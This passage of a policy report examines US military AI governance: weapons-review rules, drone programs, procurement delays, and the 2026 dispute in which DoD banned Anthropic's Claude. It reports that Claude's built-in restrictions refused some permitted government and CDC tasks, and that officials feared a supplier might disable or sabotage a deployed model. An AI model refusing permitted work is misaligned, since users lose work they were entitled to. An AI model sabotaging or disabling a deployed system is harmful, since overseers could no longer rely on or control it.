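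The legal review is hard to apply to software that changes often. The directive calls for legal review of a "modification" but does not define the word. Suppose the drone's builders retrain its image-recognition model every month as the enemy changes its camouflage. If every retraining counts as a modification, lawyers would have to review the drone twelve times a year. If only large changes count, a series of small updates could turn it into a weapon that no lawyer has examined.

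The directive covers the testing of updates more fully than their legal review. After each change, testers check that critical safety features still work, using simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. New behavior needs extra tests, and a large change may require retesting the whole system. The automated tools could keep monthly testing manageable, but the directive provides no equivalent way to speed up legal review.

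### Replicator

Replicator ought to be a good test of whether the approval process causes delay. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, who had signed the revised directive months earlier, launched it in 2023 with a target of several thousand cheap, expendable drones within two years.

But Replicator is a poor test of senior review, because many of its drones may never have needed it. Hicks told reporters that Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop. A drone whose operator picks the target is exempt no matter how many DoD buys, so a shortfall in deliveries would not by itself be evidence that review causes delay. Three months into the program, Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, predicted obstacles in technology, personnel and procurement.

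The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator late in 2025, and DoD requested about $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that buying drones is now the easy part, and they blame slow progress on software systems that don't connect with each other. Each military service is building its own system to coordinate drones and other weapons, each manufacturer supplies another, and much of the effort goes into linking old equipment. Bondar and Mande want faster adoption, but they don't list senior review among the causes of delay. They would extend the directive to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, which could bring more systems under review.

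DoD's recent reforms support the same conclusion. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to deal with an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). In November, he issued guidance to reform what Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, calls "historically lengthy approval processes" for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. Many of those weapons defend bases or ships under an operator's supervision and would be exempt from senior review, so most of the delay in approving them must have other causes.

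### What Ukraine's drones show

CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones each month, but they are much less autonomous than implied by critics who think American rules are too slow and often cite Ukraine as the alternative. A typical strike with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software routinely recognizes targets or helps with navigation, but a human usually still chooses what to hit.

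In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could correct their course and keep flying after losing the radio signal. A US drone used this way would probably count as semi-autonomous, so it would need testing and a legal review but no signatures from the under secretaries. Skipping a step like senior review therefore can't explain most of Ukraine's lead in drones.

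Russia may have gone further. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish and that Russia has "come closest", but they later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. If the stronger claim is right, an American equivalent would need senior review, and Russia gains experience from each attack that the United States does not. Neither account gives the V2U's error rate, so it is hard to say how much Russia gains from using it.

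Ukraine and the United States also differ in ways that have little to do with weapons policy. Volunteers started Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, as a digital map in 2016, and it grew as soldiers asked for more. Ukraine could build for new drones first and connect older equipment afterward, whereas the US military has to link up a huge stock of older systems. Ukrainian units also learn from daily combat on their own soil. American forces would often be using such weapons from an ally's territory, and they could lose the right to be there after a serious mistake.

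### The argument that the rules are too weak

Human rights and arms control groups argue that Directive 3000.09 stops too little. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that officials can waive the review, that no weapon was known to have gone through it and that DoD would not say whether any had. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic added that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is, and that the new one does nothing to stop autonomous weapons from spreading to other countries. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations that have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

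A DoD spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the directive is meant to let the department field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully if it needs them, and was never meant as a ban. The directive deliberately leaves the term "appropriate" flexible. A 2018 US government paper said that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

That last argument depends on how well a particular weapon performs, which testing is supposed to find out, so it supports strict tests at least as much as quick approval.

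### The overdue revision

In NSPM-11, his June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, President Trump told DoD to update the directive within 90 days and review the policy every year after that. The deadline fell in early September. By early December, DoD had published no new version, so the 2023 text was still the only public one.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, objected within a week. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. An ally might then withdraw access to its bases or airspace, and an enemy aware of this could try to trick an American weapon into causing such an incident. He asked for answers by June 26 on what safeguards the new version would have and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. Horowitz was less worried.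 He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, though he thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force.

Congress has so far concentrated on finding out what DoD does. The Congressional Research Service lists three duties already in law:

- DoD must tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it.
- It must send them a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, through 2029.
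- It must notify Congress of any waiver.

These reports could finally show Congress whether senior review takes weeks or years, though the public may never see the figures.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill would write the existing review process into law. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could then no longer waive the process, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version would mostly direct DoD to update its own policy, which leaves it more discretion.

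Some of the Senate's provisions could restrict weapons more than the current directive does. Autonomous weapons would have to allow for human supervision, give operators a way to intervene and keep records of how they selected targets. Read strictly, that could rule out the tank-hunting drone, which is designed to keep working after the enemy has cut its radio link. A drone that explodes on impact would also have trouble preserving its records unless it had transmitted them beforehand. The committee's text would make DoD's operational testing office responsible for checking these weapons, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The added testing would cause delays because the office would have fewer people to do it.

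It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), but Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before over the war with Iran. Congress had not passed a final bill by September (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and there was no news of final passage by early December.

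## Buying AI: procurement delays and limits set by companies

Private companies build most of the AI that DoD wants, so a new system usually has to get through the department's purchasing process before soldiers can use it. Companies can also limit what the military does with their products. In 2026, a dispute over such limits led DoD to ban the only AI model then available on its classified networks.

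### From a product to a unit

A purchase begins with a requirement, a written description of what a unit needs. The program office then has to find the money, and DoD starts planning each budget about two years before it can spend the money. DoD then has to award a contract. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs say that awarding a contract under the standard federal rules can take two years, including up to a year for internal approval. DoD can move faster by using an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most of those rules. In July 2025 it used these agreements to hire four leading AI companies for up to $200 million each.

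The software also needs an authorization to operate. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), Sean Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, examines this process in the Army, Navy and Air Force. He puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer but gives no data for the figure. Approval for the Army's office networks does not cover a device in the field, which needs a separate assessment. A company that handles classified information must also get a security clearance for its facilities. The vetting took 18 months for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

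Even approved software may lack usable data. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy gave the services 30 days to hand over catalogs of their data, which makes the data easier to find. But if the Army and Navy label data differently, engineers have to reformat it before they can retrain or test a Navy model for the Army.

| Step | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Requirement | No figure for AI |
| Budget | About two years from planning to spending |
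| Contract | Up to two years under standard rules (Veterans Affairs) |
| Facility clearance, for secret work | 18 months (Anthropic) |
| Authorization to operate | Three to six months or longer |
| Data access | 30 days to deliver catalogs; no figure for usable data |
| Updates | Target of 30 days after a model's public release |

Adding these times together would overstate the total, because some steps overlap and a unit can skip several by using software DoD has already bought. But DoD cannot meet its 30-day target for new models if each one needs a new authorization that takes three months.

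OpenAI and xAI were among the four companies that DoD hired in July 2025. Their chatbots joined GenAI.mil, the department's shared portal for AI tools, on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). That was more than 13 months after the hiring, although the agreements also covered other work. OpenAI's product first went through months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

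### What GAO found

GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies. It analyzed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. Four of the acquisitions were DoD's: Maven; Project Linchpin, the Army's shared infrastructure for building and testing AI; Cyclops, targeting software for the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle; and NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot. The sample is too small to represent all federal purchases.

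Officials at these agencies and the Department of Commerce described the same six problems:

- too few technical experts;
- unclear rights to data and intellectual property;
- slow, traditional contracting;
- poorly defined requirements and contract terms;
- difficulty testing AI before and after buying it;
- unpredictable costs.

Army officials rejected proposals to license AI for the XM-30 because of the price, about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year across the fleet. Linchpin's staff said the usual pattern of developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not suit AI.

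DoD first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries because the contracts had never clearly specified them. They are now adding performance requirements before they award the next contracts.

In June 2023, GAO reported that DoD had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and warned that its "fragmented approach" risked waste, according to Inside Defense. In 2026, GAO found that DoD still did not require officials to record what they learned from AI purchases. DoD agreed to change this.

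### Is procurement the main bottleneck?

None of the six problems GAO listed is an ethics review, which supports the view that procurement causes more delay than ethics reviews do. But GAO asked officials about purchasing, so they had less reason to mention ethics, and GAO did not measure how many months each problem added.

Purchasing problems and responsible-AI requirements also overlap. GAO lists testing as a purchasing problem, and testing is also the main way to satisfy the "reliable" principle. The "traceable" principle depends on documents that a vendor may not provide unless the contract requires them. The 2022 Pathway therefore directed CDAO to help develop an Acquisition Toolkit with standard clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights. The toolkit was still unfinished in September 2025, and officials at all the agencies in GAO's review said they had to work out on their own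 how to buy AI. Finishing this part of the Responsible AI work would probably have sped up purchases.

The military services also duplicate one another's testing. In Courtney's example, the Air Force has a model that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, Navy testers would run their own evaluation and would not have to accept, or even read, the Air Force's evidence. Ships and aircraft need some different tests, but the services could save time without accepting a less reliable product if they agreed on what counts as good evidence. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive obstacles only as they come up, so Courtney wants a permanent system in which the services give weight to one another's approvals.

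### What the founders object to

Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, mainly criticizes cost-plus contracts, under which DoD pays a company's expenses plus a profit. He argues they reward slow, expensive work. Anduril prefers to develop products with its own money and sell them finished. Palantir, led by co-founder Alex Karp, sued the Army in 2016 for planning to build a new intelligence system without properly considering commercial software, and won. Both complaints are about purchasing rules that existed long before the AI Ethical Principles.

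Luckey has argued that smarter weapons can be more humane, because a simple land mine cannot tell a school bus from a tank. This supports building autonomous weapons more than it shows that DoD takes too long to review them. Karp directs his ethical criticism largely at Silicon Valley. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska fault engineers and technology companies for turning away from military work.

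Both men would profit from the changes they want. Anduril sells drones and other autonomous weapons, and Palantir sells Maven's software. Luckey also has some influence over policy, since Hegseth chose him, Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich to lead a study called Project Meridian, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's reporting. The two men could still be right about cost-plus contracts, and GAO's officials also complained about slow purchasing, but their financial interest is a reason to want delivery times from someone who isn't selling the product.

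### What the 2025 reforms removed

Hegseth's drone memorandum of July 10, 2025 rescinded policies that restricted the purchase and use of small drones. It let colonels and Navy captains buy and test them without approval from higher headquarters. It also reclassified small drones as consumables, closer to ammunition than to aircraft, to reduce the paperwork when a unit loses one.

The following month, DoD abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process the Joint Staff had used to validate the services' requirements. In November, Hegseth announced a wider overhaul of acquisition. He made commercial products the preferred choice and put new portfolio executives in charge of groups of related programs, giving them more freedom to move money between programs.

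These reforms cut steps from the requirements and contracting stages but left the AI Ethical Principles and senior review in place. A colonel who buys a drone that selects its own targets may still need the under secretaries' approval. DoD's choice of what to cut suggests it saw purchasing as a large part of the problem, though there appears to be no public comparison of delivery times before and after the reforms.

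### Google leaves Maven

Limits set by suppliers first became a serious issue for military AI in 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Maven and some resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew its Maven contract when it expired in 2019, and it published AI principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

Google kept working until the contract ended, which gave DoD months to prepare. Other contractors carried on, Palantir later became Maven's main software supplier, and the system eventually spread across the military. Google's exit may have delayed the project or deprived it of skilled engineers, but no public figure measures either effect. Maven officials told GAO that they had given several AI vendors small contracts to try out their products before making larger purchases, which also makes losing any one supplier less damaging.

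### From restrictions to contracts

The leading AI companies later dropped many of their limits on military use. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and that December it announced a partnership with Anduril on defenses against drones. In November 2024, Meta allowed US national security agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models. Google withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

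Anthropic moved in the same direction. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 the company's terms for DoD allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude would select and strike targets by itself.

### The Anthropic dispute

In fall 2025, Anthropic and DoD began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. DoD asked for an any-lawful-use clause, which would let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, even one that Anthropic's policy prohibited. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause in every DoD contract for AI services.

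Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help DoD switch suppliers if it found Anthropic's terms unacceptable.

DoD answered that elected and appointed officials, not a company, should decide how the military uses its tools. According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said that DoD had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the two restrictions would have had little immediate effect on operations, and the dispute was mainly about who had the final say.

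Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept DoD's terms. If he refused, DoD would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The designation would imply that Claude was a danger to national security, while invoking the Act would imply that Claude was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

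The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for DoD and others. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal decision on March 3. On March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying the decision, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

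### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, U.S. District Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond.

Lin also rejected the technical case for the designation. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once DoD deployed it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin replied that DoD and its cloud providers test each new version before use, and that the government had not explained why those tests would miss any sabotage.

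Two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit appeals panel reached the opposite result on September 25, holding in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that DoD had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from completing some tasks for government users. DoD was also unsure that Claude would work when needed, after a disagreement over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. In the majority's view, DoD excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

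Differences in the wording of the two laws may explain part of the split. The law before Lin covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers manipulation by "any person". An American company with no hostile intent fits more easily under "any person". At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern applies to every large AI model, including those DoD bought instead.

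On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, Bot Mutiny reported. Seventeen former officials supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). On November 20, with the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it. No decision had been reported by early December.

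### Did the limits or the ban cause delay?

Claude spread through the military despite Anthropic's restrictions. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that Claude was the only model on DoD's classified systems in February and that the military had used it in the January raid against Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro.

Few documented cases show Anthropic's limits blocking government work. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version instead of the government one. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Separately, an Anthropic executive raised questions with a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei then told DoD that the company had no objection, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the work. The clearest setback was that Claude stayed off GenAI.mil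 while Anthropic and DoD negotiated.

DoD's better argument is that supplier limits make planning harder. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful uses of an essential tool. A commander who suspects that software might block a task has to prepare a backup, even if it never does. That burden is real, though DoD has not published an estimate of it.

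The ban's disruption is easier to see. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran days after Trump's order. Military staff and contractors told Air Force Times (2026) that they considered Claude better than the alternatives, and some were delaying the switch. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explained that replacing the model on a network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

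*Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (Capacity, 2026) reported that some users warned of an 18-month replacement, but it took about seven months. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reported in early October that DoD had stopped using Claude, having missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained it. No public evidence shows that the switch delayed a particular operation, but it took up staff time that could have gone into new systems. It also left DoD with several suppliers instead of one it had relied on heavily.

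Lin noted that the government had shown no harm from more than five months under her injunction. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the injunction let DoD change suppliers and the designation under the other law stayed in force.

The case could also slow later purchases. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had lost contracts and had to re-engineer products containing Anthropic's technology. After the appeals ruling, the technology trade group CCIA warned of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Companies that fear the same treatment may accept DoD's terms quickly or avoid military work, but it is too early to know which will be more common.

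### NSPM-11's rules for suppliers

In June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, Trump's NSPM-11 set rules for all national security suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) explains that agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Trump also gave DoD and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing processes so they can bring in advanced models quickly.

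Contracts must also ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that national security agencies rely on. A model installed on DoD's own network, out of the supplier's reach, could meet this rule. A model that runs on the supplier's computers would meet it less easily, since the supplier can normally switch it off. The rule also has to allow for updates. If DoD wants each new model within 30 days, suppliers must keep changing the system, and DoD has to test every version to know what changed.
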